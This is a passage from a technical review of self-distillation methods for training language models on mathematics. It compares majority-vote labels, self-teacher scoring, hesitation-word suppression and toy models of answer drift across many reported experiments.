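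With their setting of β = 0.1, however, the penalty continues past that level. Its downward push is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(−βℓ)), which is 0.50 when a token has its initial probability and still 0.44 when the probability has dropped to a tenth of that. The penalty stays mild because it has a small weight in the total loss and applies to at most one dissenting rollout per problem, of up to 1,024 tokens.

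Guo and colleagues tested CoDA on five sets of contest-level problems. Qwen3-4B rose from 52.0% to 53.7% with the consensus half alone and to 54.6% with the penalty added, compared with 54.8% for the reference-solution method. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 29.7% to 36.1% with the full method, slightly above the 35.8% with reference solutions. The paper gives two different scores for the consensus half alone on the smaller model, 34.4% and 35.3%, so the penalty added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. None of these comparisons includes repeated runs, so differences of this size could be partly chance.

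When the vote is wrong, the penalty can suppress a correct rollout. In the group where five rollouts end in 8, the suppressed rollout could be the one that found the correct answer, 2. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat the penalty as a stabiliser, not as a judgement that the dissenting rollout is wrong.

Dissenting rollouts are also useful in CANON, which has no such penalty. When Gkountouras and colleagues left them out of training, accuracy on AMC fell from 76.5% to 73.0%. Which agreeing rollout is shown seems to matter less. On Qwen3-1.7B, CoDA scored 36.1% with the shortest and 35.3% with either the longest or a random one.

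### How often the vote is right

Li and colleagues compared U-OPSD's consensus answers with the answer key on 64 training problems. About 60 problems had enough agreement to get a label, and 86.7% of those labels (about 52) matched the key. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 93%.

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on 29,434 problems with Qwen3-4B and found almost the same rate. At least half of the eight rollouts gave the same answer on 91% of the problems, and that consensus answer was right on 87% of those. Accuracy was much lower on the 9,218 problems where no more than six rollouts agreed. Of these, 28% had no answer with at least half the votes, and the consensus answer was right on only 69% of the rest. These figures imply an accuracy of about 93% on the problems where seven or eight rollouts agreed.

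Average label accuracy overstates the accuracy of the labels that U-OPSD learns from. Problems on which all rollouts agree raise the average but provide no training signal. U-OPSD learns only from problems on which at least one rollout disagrees with the majority, and those labels are wrong more often.

Wrong labels seem to do little damage to the final score. As a diagnostic, Guo and colleagues used the answer key to remove every problem with a wrong consensus answer from the consensus half of CoDA. Training was steadier, but the average score barely changed, going from 53.7% to 53.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 35.3% to 35.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. This may be because the self-teacher already discounts implausible solutions. Removing a problem also removes any useful training it offered, such as how to lay out a solution, and that loss could cancel the benefit of cleaner labels.

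### Why stricter votes gave worse results

Requiring more agreement lowered accuracy in CANON and U-OPSD, where the voted rollout goes into the self-teacher's prompt. When CANON used only questions where at least half the rollouts agreed, its AMC score dropped from 76.5% to 72.1%. With U-OPSD, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.6% at a threshold of 0.3, 57.1% at 0.5 and 44.4% at 0.9. Stricter votes should still give cleaner labels, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) recommends strict criteria when the vote serves as a reward, because rewarding a weak majority can amplify noise.

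The last of these figures comes from a run that should have made no updates. With the default eight rollouts, a threshold of 0.9 requires all eight to agree, which leaves U-OPSD no dissenting rollout to train on. The score is close to the untrained model's 43.6%, and the remaining 0.8 points may be what choosing the best checkpoint adds by chance.

The difference between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 is more informative, but small. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds problems on which only three of eight rollouts agree, and the score rises by 1.5 points. That is less than the 2.8-point gap between two results at the same threshold of 0.5, the 57.1% here and the 54.3% that Li and colleagues report in their main comparison. The safest reading is that the weaker votes did no visible harm.

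CANON's results show that a threshold can remove questions that gain more from training, on average, than the ones it keeps. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 questions from twelve experiments and grouped them by how many rollouts agreed before training. Where fewer than half agreed, pass@1 rose by 21.5 points if the consensus answer was right and by 2.6 points if it was wrong, for an average of about 10 points. Where at least half agreed, the average rise was about 4 points, including the few questions where the majority was wrong and accuracy fell. The model already answered most of the high-agreement questions correctly, so it had less to gain on them.

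A threshold of one half thus discards many wrong labels, but also the problems with the most room for improvement. The figures do not prove that a wrong solution helps on its own question. The student trained on all the questions in a benchmark together, so it may have improved on a question with a wrong consensus answer because of what it learned from the others.

### Giving the vote something to rest on

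Filtering by agreement helped in *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026). Each of its 551 training questions came from a document in a collection of mathematical web pages. The model, acting as its own teacher, reads the document and writes eight solutions. Training uses the question only if at least four solutions agree on the answer, and keeps only the solutions with that consensus answer. The student, which never sees the document, mainly learns to imitate these solutions. Also scoring the student's own rollouts token by token helped only modestly more.

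Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 62.0% on 50 held-out questions, a gain of eight correct answers, as graded against a larger model's majority vote. On four public mathematics benchmarks without documents, the accuracy of a majority vote over eight samples rose from 20.2% to 35.4%. Stein and colleagues attribute the advantage over unfiltered imitation to the filter.

This is compatible with the results from CANON and U-OPSD. In GATES the student imitates the selected text, so it learns to copy any wrong solution that passes the filter. In the other two methods the student learns from scores on its own text, and a wrong solution only shifts those scores. Stein and colleagues had also dropped questions with fewer than five agreeing answers before training, so the filter probably worked mostly by removing individual dissenting solutions rather than whole questions during training.

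The document can raise the chance that each sample is right, which extra samples can't do. If reading the relevant passage raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.6, adding samples makes the majority vote more likely to be right, whereas at 0.4 it makes the vote more likely to be wrong. But someone must find a suitable document for each question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a tool, whose output can correct a popular wrong answer before it is rewarded.

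Chen and colleagues' method, STONE, instead takes the vote on easier problems when at most six of eight rollouts agree on the original. The model writes three simpler related problems and attempts each eight times, and STONE keeps up to two on which at least six attempts agree. When the self-teacher scores the student's rollout on the original problem, its prompt includes the worked solutions to the kept problems, without their final answers, but no sibling rollout.

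Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, found that 78% of the easier problems that Qwen3-4B, in thinking mode, kept were well posed and correctly answered. The share was similar whether the vote on the original problem was wrong (81%) or right (78%). Without thinking mode, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.3% after this training, 12 points more than U-OPSD's published score. Agreement thus seems to be more useful on problems within the model's reach, though agreement on those problems doesn't directly show whether the original answer is right.

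### Could Qwen models have improved anyway?

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, some of which improve even when the reward is random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

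Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's usual clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, amplifies a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

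A third group of researchers considers the clipping effect too small to matter. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, partly because the gains also appear outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. The prompt can evidently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

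The prompt's format also affects scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one of the earlier studies omitted the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can considerably change the starting score of Qwen's mathematics models. A model that starts with a low score because of formatting can gain many points without learning any mathematics.

This matters for TTRL, whose largest average gain was on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model may have gained some of its 36.7 points on MATH-500 even with uninformative rewards. TTRL also added 15.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen's peculiarities can't explain all of the method's gains.

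Gkountouras and colleagues address the objection in two ways. First, they replaced the voted rollout with a placeholder with no content and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy on AMC went from 66.0% to 66.6%, so the training procedure alone does not produce the gain, though other kinds of text in the self-teacher's prompt did produce part of it. Second, they tested CANON on seven models from four families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.1 points. SmolLM3-3B improved by 1.6 to 5.5 points and Gemma-4-E4B by 3.0 to 15.4.

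These are good controls for training on the test questions. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and had no comparable placeholder. Chen and colleagues' version of U-OPSD raised Gemma-4-E4B's average accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9% without thinking mode and from 60.6% to 61.9% with it. The reference-solution method reached 50.0% and 62.9%. There is therefore much less evidence outside Qwen that a vote improves performance on new questions.

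Voting also needs answers that a program can extract and compare. This is easy with numbers or option letters, but two essays or medical explanations can agree in substance without sharing a sentence. For such text, Gkountouras and colleagues suggest picking the response most similar to the others, but they have not tested this. Most of the models are also small. Zuo and colleagues trained one with 32 billion parameters, but the largest in the self-distillation experiments is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, whose average rose from 75.8% to 77.5% with U-OPSD.

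## Whether the teacher finds errors or follows what it was shown

Using a correct sibling as a teacher signal makes sense if a model that has seen a right answer can tell where another attempt went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues give this rationale for SDPO, which they say uses the model's ability to identify its own mistakes in retrospect. But the self-teacher could also produce plausible scores more simply, by predicting text that resembles the solution in its prompt and giving lower scores to anything that differs.

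In the equation example, both accounts predict a low score for "add", which is wrong and absent from the sibling. They differ on "divide", which is right but also absent from the sibling. A self-teacher that finds errors should score "divide" as high as "subtract", while one that follows its prompt should score "subtract" higher.

Most direct tests of the rationale use reference solutions, which researchers can check for correctness in advance. In this respect, the tests are easier than using sibling rollouts, because a sibling may have reached its answer by luck.

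### Solving with the answer and spotting mistakes

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, audited self-distillation on mathematics with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first tested what the self-teacher can do when it writes text itself. The model retried problems it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, with and without the worked solution in its prompt.

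For the recovery test, two judge models marked the first mathematical error in each of 50 student rollouts per model size. The researchers cut each rollout just after the error, and the self-teacher completed it. A completion counted as successful only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution. The table gives the percentage of successful completions.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
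|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, problem only | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Hard problems, with the solution | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recovery, problem only | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Recovery, with another problem's solution | 41.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Recovery, with the solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

Showing the self-teacher a solution to the problem raised recovery by 22.5 to 26 points, while showing it a solution to a different problem lowered recovery. The self-teacher therefore uses the solution's problem-specific content. But it could recover by starting again from the solution in its prompt, without finding the error. In a blind review of improved answers to the hard problems, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution and only 45.7% were independent of it.

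Qiu and Agarwal tested error recognition directly with 200 pairs of unfinished rollouts per model size. Each pair came from the same rollout, with one ending before the error and the other after it. The self-teacher had to judge whether each unfinished rollout was correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. The two larger models flagged a smaller share with the solution than without it.

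It judged both members of a pair correctly in 6.5% to 13% of cases, while random guessing would get both right in 25%. Unreadable replies counted as wrong, but even if a fifth of all replies were unreadable, roughly the worst case here, guessing would still get both right in about 16% of cases.

The self-teacher had thinking mode on in this test, so it could reason before giving its verdict, whereas in SDPO it scores without writing anything first. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier work showing that locating an error can require written reasoning, which would make errors harder to find for a model that only scores.

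### Whether the token scores favour correct work

SDPO, however, uses the teacher's token probabilities rather than a stated verdict. A model might fail to say that a step is wrong but still give the wrong tokens a low probability, so Qiu and Agarwal also examined the probabilities. Adding the solution increased the forward KL divergence between self-teacher and student in every setting they tried, so it did change the probabilities.

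The changes had little to do with correctness. If the self-teacher mainly corrected mistakes, its predictions should diverge more from incorrect rollouts than from correct ones. But in most settings, the incorrect rollout had the larger average divergence over 512 tokens only about half the time, which is chance level. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model, where incorrect rollouts temporarily had the larger divergence more often than chance.

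A second test is closer to what SDPO computes. From a point just before a known error, the student generated four alternative continuations of 128 tokens each. The researchers picked one by averaging log(T/S), SDPO's reverse-KL advantage, over its tokens. For comparison, they also picked the one to which the student assigned the highest probability. They measured the quality of each choice by completing it four times.

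| Success rate of the chosen continuation | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the student's own probability | 57.4 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| Chosen by the informed self-teacher's score | 63.1 | 74.3 | 79.3 |

Only the gain on the smallest model was statistically reliable.

Averages over many tokens can hide a useful signal at a few positions. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), about 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total gap between self-teacher and student. Qiu and Agarwal also estimated that choosing between the student's and the self-teacher's preferred token at 135 decision points, with knowledge of the outcome, would have raised the success rate by 11.3 points. But a critic trained to make this choice did no better than chance on new cases.

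Some kinds of privileged information seem to focus the teacher's scores on errors more than others do. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds on three agent benchmarks. The useful kinds concentrated the signal on steps with errors. How much the information helped the teacher solve the task did not reliably predict its usefulness. So a self-teacher can respond to errors, but its success at solving the task doesn't show that it will.

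Qiu and Agarwal also tried teaching corrections more directly, by fine-tuning students on verified repairs of the students' own mistakes. The students became better at predicting such repairs, but when they had to continue from an error in new problems, they did worse than students trained with ordinary self-distillation. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test questions per model, most of which the untrained model could already solve.

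### Separating the solution from the thinking mode

If the scores single out errors so poorly, the accuracy gains from self-distillation need another explanation. Thinking mode may be one. In the combination that worked best for Zhao and colleagues, only the self-teacher uses thinking mode, so it has that advantage over the student as well as the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal separated the effect of the solution from that of thinking mode by removing the solution and keeping the difference in thinking mode between teacher and student. After 100 updates, students whose self-teacher saw only the problem outscored those whose self-teacher also saw the solution by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. The students were tested on five sets of contest problems with thinking mode off. The 1.4-point difference could be chance. When the students were tested with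 thinking mode on, the differences were small and neither group scored consistently higher.

They call this "reasoning arbitrage". The model already reasons better in thinking mode, and training makes some of that ability available when that mode is off. The solution isn't needed for this and eventually hindered it.

The result conflicts with that of Li, Xue and colleagues, who used the same combination of modes and found that the solution added 0.8 points. The length of training may explain some of the difference. In Qiu and Agarwal's runs, the solution added 1.0 to 1.9 points after 20 updates, but this advantage had reversed by update 100.

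When teacher and student use the same mode, any change from training must come from showing the teacher the solution, because without it a frozen self-teacher would match the student and training would have no effect. With thinking mode on for both, ordinary self-distillation left the models 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started after 100 updates.

But a modified version, Purified OPSD by Shen and colleagues, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. It discounts the part of the signal that the solution produces without the problem, and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions. Qiu and Agarwal compared the purified and ordinary targets on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using the same loss for both. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with the purified target and fell to 52.4% with the ordinary one. So the solution contains something worth learning, but the ordinary scores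 also pull the model toward the solution's text, which can outweigh the benefit.

### Changing only the text in the prompt

Three studies kept the training procedure fixed and changed only what the self-teacher saw. Gkountouras and colleagues did this with CANON. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared final answers, reference solutions and the student's own correct rollouts. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference solution with a worked example from a different problem. All the scores below come from 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with teacher and student in the same mode, so a difference in thinking mode can't explain the results. The last two columns are averages over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 contests.

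| Text shown to the self-teacher | Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC | Gkountouras and colleagues, GPQA | Zhang, Tan and colleagues | Ichihara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.0 | 43.9 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| Nothing useful added | 66.6 | 44.8 | – | 0.8 |
| Final answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 | 19.0 | 15.3 |
| Solution to another problem | 69.9 | 47.7 | – | 26.1 |
| Reference solution | – | – | 20.8 | 23.1 |
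| Model's own solution, chosen by vote | 76.5 | 54.6 | – | – |
| Model's own solution, confirmed by answer key | 76.9 | 62.5 | 27.5 | – |

In each study, the final answer contributed little. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also measured where each kind of text changed the self-teacher's predictions. The answer alone produced a large divergence on the final answer's tokens (0.53 per token) but very little on the reasoning (0.02). A correct rollout more than tripled the divergence on the reasoning. When they removed the boxed answer from that rollout, accuracy fell only from 27.5% to 25.8%, although the remaining text may still have revealed the answer.

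The two studies differ on whether the solution must be for the problem at hand. On AMC, CANON gained 3.9 points over the untrained model with a solution to a different problem and 10.5 with a solution to the right one, so about two thirds of the gain depended on the match. Ichihara and colleagues found no benefit from a match. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 20.4% to 31.1% with the right problem's solution and to 41.4% with another problem's.

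Ichihara and colleagues also gave the self-teacher the same algebra example throughout training. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.5% accuracy when the example was correct and 29.6% when it contained an error that changed its answer. But training with "1 + 1" as the example reduced accuracy to 4.3%, and physics examples reduced it to 15.9%. They conclude that a substantial worked math example changes how the self-teacher scores, whatever problem the example solves.

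These numbers may be unreliable. When the self-teacher saw only the problem, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 0.8%. A frozen teacher with the same mode and input as the student should have caused no change, so the inputs must have differed in some way. Ichihara and colleagues pad the two prompts separately before adding the student's rollout, which may be the cause. Whatever caused the drop could also have affected the other conditions, each of which had only one training run.

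The source of the solutions may explain much of the conflict. Every solution in CANON's comparison came from the model itself, including those the answer key confirmed. Ichihara and colleagues used solutions from a dataset. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tried both and got 6.7 points more with the model's own rollouts. Solutions that follow a model's own way of working may help it more, in which case Qiu and Agarwal's audit could understate how much a sibling rollout helps.

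The advantage over reference solutions that Zhang, Tan and colleagues found could partly reflect length, though, because they always chose the longest correct rollout. When every rollout failed, they showed the reference solution instead.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the self-teacher finds errors. CANON's results show that it uses the content of a solution to the right problem, but it could do that by following the solution. The student does gain more from the self-teacher than from the solution text alone. Fine-tuning directly on the same consensus solutions raised accuracy on AMC by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.5 when the self-teacher scored the student's rollouts.

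### Two valid solutions, two sets of scores

A more direct way to detect whether the teacher is following the solution it was shown is to replace that solution with another correct one. The student's errors stay the same, so the teacher's scores should hardly change if they depend on those errors.

Suppose a second sibling in the equation example divides both sides by 2 first, and the self-teacher's probabilities shift accordingly. The numbers for the second sibling are invented.

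| | "add" | "subtract" | "divide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Self-teacher, sibling subtracts first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Self-teacher, sibling divides first | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| SDPO advantage, sibling subtracts first | −1.10 | +0.85 | 0 |
| SDPO advantage, sibling divides first | −1.10 | −1.10 | +1.95 |

The mistake gets the same score in both cases. But with the second sibling, "subtract" gets the same penalty, although it is correct. Zhang, Ma and colleagues note in their analysis of self-distillation that the checker may accept many continuations that differ from the demonstrated one.

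Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, measured this effect on 500 mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. For each problem, they took two valid solutions and one student rollout, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions under each solution at the same positions. This divergence ranges from 0, meaning no difference, to a maximum of 0.69, and would be 0.25 in the invented example. In one of their real examples, the five most likely next tokens under each solution had only one token in common.

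Some difference is harmless, since two methods can reasonably suggest different next steps. Saadi and Wang acknowledge this, but argue that the student shouldn't learn the accidents of one write-up. Their remedy hides a random part of the solution, typically 30% of its tokens, and does so four times. The self-teacher scores the rollout once with each partial version, and the student learns from the average. If Tₘ is the prediction with version m, T̄ the average prediction and S the student's, then

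E[KL(Tₘ‖S)] = E[KL(Tₘ‖T̄)] + KL(T̄‖S).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the student, so training on random partial versions of the solution is the same as training toward the average of the teacher's predictions across them. Predictions that the teacher still makes when parts of the solution are removed keep their weight, while those that depend on one passage lose some of it.

This made the predictions less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of the problems, without making them more spread out. On four models, average contest accuracy was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than with the full-solution method. Both the sensitivity and the improvement are therefore real, but the effect on accuracy looks modest. CANON scored slightly lower on AMC with three consensus solutions than with one (75.6% against 76.5%), even though a group with several correct siblings would seem to offer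 the same benefit without hiding anything.

Qiu and Agarwal cite *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne et al., 2026), which addresses the same question, as evidence that a self-teacher's targets can move toward the supplied solution rather than toward correctness. This fits the near-chance ranking of correct and incorrect rollouts in their own audit and the changes that Saadi and Wang measured.

*PAST* (2026) proves with a toy problem that a teacher's perfect knowledge can be useless to a student who lacks the information behind it. An answer is a string of bits, and it is correct only if all its bits are equal. With eight bits, a student that tosses a fair coin for each one succeeds with probability 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. The teacher sees the student's finished string and predicts its last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote its own answers, it would repeat that bit eight times and always succeed.

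But the last bit is 0 as often as 1, whatever came before it, so over many rollouts the teacher's predictions average 50:50 at every position. The student already predicts 50:50, so training it toward the teacher with forward KL changes nothing. Similarly, when siblings choose at random between two equally good methods, the student can't predict which one the next sibling will use, so on average it can learn only the mixture.

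### How a teacher that knows the answer trains away hesitation

Sometimes the student learns to behave as though it had the solution too. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* reports that trained students, who saw only the question, referred to "the given solution". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, observed the same habit in models that use thinking mode, where students justified a step by citing a solution they didn't have.

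A less visible effect is that the model hesitates less. Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "maybe" and then check a step or try another approach, but a model with the solution in its prompt has little need to do this. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often ten such words appeared in answers to 100 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the answers with different text in its prompt. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

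| Text in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Hesitation words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its preliminary thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

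The full solution cut the number of hesitation words by 95%. Most of that drop comes from shorter answers, but the words also became a third as frequent within the text. SDPO's default setting corresponds to the second row, where the effect is much milder.

A self-teacher passes this confidence on when it scores the student's text. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had two versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher score the same rollouts from a smaller student. The version without privileged information supported the student's words of reconsideration, while the version with it penalised them. In a rollout with a wrong answer, the informed teacher gave "But wait" scores of −1.96 and −4.97, at a point where reconsidering might have helped. In one with a right answer, it gave one "but" a score of −12.70, which means it assigned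 the word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did.

These scores suggest that the teacher does not find errors. The student's doubt in the first rollout was justified, and a teacher looking for the mistake should have encouraged that doubt.

Kaur and colleagues then trained five models with thinking mode on, using full reference solutions. Average accuracy over three contests fell for all five. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most, falling from 37.2% to 30.8%, the 17% relative drop that Robert and Qader cite. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5% to 57.8%, and an Olmo model fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

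Distillation itself did not cause the harm. Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when the 8-billion-parameter teacher saw only the problem, and dropped to 35.0% when the same teacher also saw the solution. The student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had seen the solution, and 3.8 times when it had not. Showing a self-teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. Robert and Qader likewise attribute the harm to the kind of information in the teacher's prompt, since the same information can help instruction-tuned models, which don't reason at such length.

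### Does losing the words cause the loss of accuracy?

Fewer hesitation words and lower accuracy could both result from something else, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. Several experiments come closer to showing one. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written those answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in its prompt. But the answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the loss of hesitation words may not explain all of the drop.

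*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) better isolates the effect of expressing uncertainty in words. It fine-tuned models on 800 of their own solutions, written with such expressions suppressed. The same DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 30% on AIME 2024, a drop equal to six of the 30 problems, and three Qwen models also lost accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also penalised the ten words in GRPO, which has no self-teacher, by giving each an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct rollouts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that penalising these words does harm, but weaker evidence that the harm comes from suppressing hesitation, because penalising any ten common words in correct answers might also disrupt training. A run that penalised neutral words instead would help distinguish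 these explanations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues restored the hesitation by adjusting the self-teacher's internal activations while it scored, so that it favoured reconsideration and avoided references to the solution. The trained students then hesitated about as often as the original model, and their accuracy on AIME and HMMT was higher than with ordinary self-distillation. Since the method changes two habits at once, the improvement can't be credited to hesitation alone. Together with the fine-tuning results, though, the improvement makes it likely that hesitation plays a causal role.

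### Short answers as efficiency or as lost checking

SDPO's answers to science questions were much shorter than GRPO's and often more accurate, which suggests that the missing text was padding. Kim and colleagues used SDPO's code and prompt on mathematics, and answers again became shorter. But the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the self-teacher saw full solutions with their thinking, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the thinking from the solutions made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

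Results were worse with a slowly updated self-teacher than with a frozen one. A teacher that follows the student's weights becomes more confident as the student does, so its next scores discourage hesitation even more.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. The coding runs tested the model on its training problems. The mathematics runs used about 14,000 different problems and tested the model on separate contests. A student that has practised a type of question hundreds of times may not need to reconsider its method, but its first approach to an unfamiliar problem is more often wrong.

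They tested this by varying the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. At 512 it fell behind GRPO. On new contest problems, it did worst after training on the smallest sets, where its training scores had risen fastest. Short answers were efficient on problems the model had practised but hurt its performance on others.

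The results also depend on the length limit used in testing. Kaur and colleagues evaluated their trained models with limits from 4,096 to 38,912 tokens. At 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the trained models matched or beat the originals because they reached an answer before the limit. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did no better and often worse, because they stopped early while the originals used the extra tokens to check and revise.

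## How the model's own errors and habits are reinforced

A self-teacher that penalises words such as "wait" changes how the model reasons on almost every problem. Training on the model's own answers can also make a wrong answer more frequent. It can make one correct approach displace the others, so that pass@k falls even though pass@1 does not. Training can also collapse, leaving a model that repeats a phrase endlessly or gives every question the same answer. These effects need different remedies. For example, a checker keeps most wrong answers out of the self-teacher's prompt, but it doesn't preserve a rare correct approach.

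### Why common approaches gain most

Nicolicioiu and colleagues derived the answer probabilities that self-distillation would reach if training ran to its optimum. They assume that the self-teacher keeps the model's initial weights. Let π₀ be the initial model, π the student, f the text of a randomly chosen correct sibling, and y any complete answer. Everything refers to the same question, so the formulas omit it. Training minimises

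E_f[KL(π ‖ π₀(· | f))] + β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the second term is an optional penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the initial model. Writing out both divergences gives

Σ_y π(y) · {(1 + β) · log π(y) − E_f[log π₀(y | f)] − β · log π₀(y)}.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Solving for the optimum π* gives

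log π*(y) = {E_f[log π₀(y | f)] + β · log π₀(y)} / (1 + β) + constant.

Now let i(y; f) = log[π₀(y | f)/π₀(y)]. This is how much the log-probability of y rises when the model sees f. At the start of training, it equals the sum of SDPO's reverse-KL advantages for the tokens in y. Substituting it gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(E_f[i(y; f)] / (1 + β)).

Reinforcement learning with a similar penalty has the optimum π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where r is the checker's mark. Two correct answers get the same mark, so the exponential factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. If one was twice as likely as the other before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

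Self-distillation preserves this ratio only if the siblings support both answers equally on average. They usually won't, because more siblings use the more common approach, and each sibling tends to raise the probability of answers that resemble it. The checker affects the result only by determining which answers can serve as f.

GRPO does not reach this ideal in practice because it reinforces the answers it happens to sample, which also favours common ones. Robert and Qader cite a law that earlier researchers fitted to reinforcement learning runs, R = −a · e^H + b, where R is performance and H is the entropy of the model's predictions. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. With self-distillation, by contrast, even the optimum is narrower than the starting point.

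### A toy model of repeated training

Suppose a model solves a problem by one of two correct approaches, using the first in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, and that seeing a sibling triples the odds of that sibling's approach. The sibling multiplies the odds of the first approach by 3 in 70% of cases and divides them by 3 in the other 30%, so the average change in the log-odds is 0.7 · log 3 − 0.3 · log 3 = 0.4 · log 3. With no penalty, training therefore multiplies the odds by 3^0.4, or 1.55. This raises them from 2.33 to 3.62, and the first approach's share of answers from 70% to 78%.

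If the updated model then supplies both the siblings and the self-teacher, the difference in shares is 0.57, so the odds grow by a factor of 3^0.57 and the share reaches 87%.

The same arithmetic applies when a wrong answer has a 60% share and the right answer has 40%. If a vote always picks the majority answer, every selected sibling is wrong, and the odds of the wrong answer triple in each round. If a checker picks the sibling, every selected sibling is right, and those odds fall to a third in each round.

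| Toy model | Start | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct approach, random correct sibling | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Common correct approach, ideal reinforcement learning | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answer, sibling picked by vote | 60% | 82% | 93% |
| Wrong answer, sibling picked by checker | 60% | 33% | 14% |

Voting speeds up the drift because it removes minority answers from the self-teacher's prompt. With a randomly chosen sibling, the wrong answer's share would rise only from 60% to 65% in the first round.

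Two correct approaches with equal shares would stay equal, but any small imbalance would grow. A penalty for drifting slows this growth but doesn't reverse it. With β = 1, the common approach would rise from 70% to 74%, instead of 78%, in the first round.

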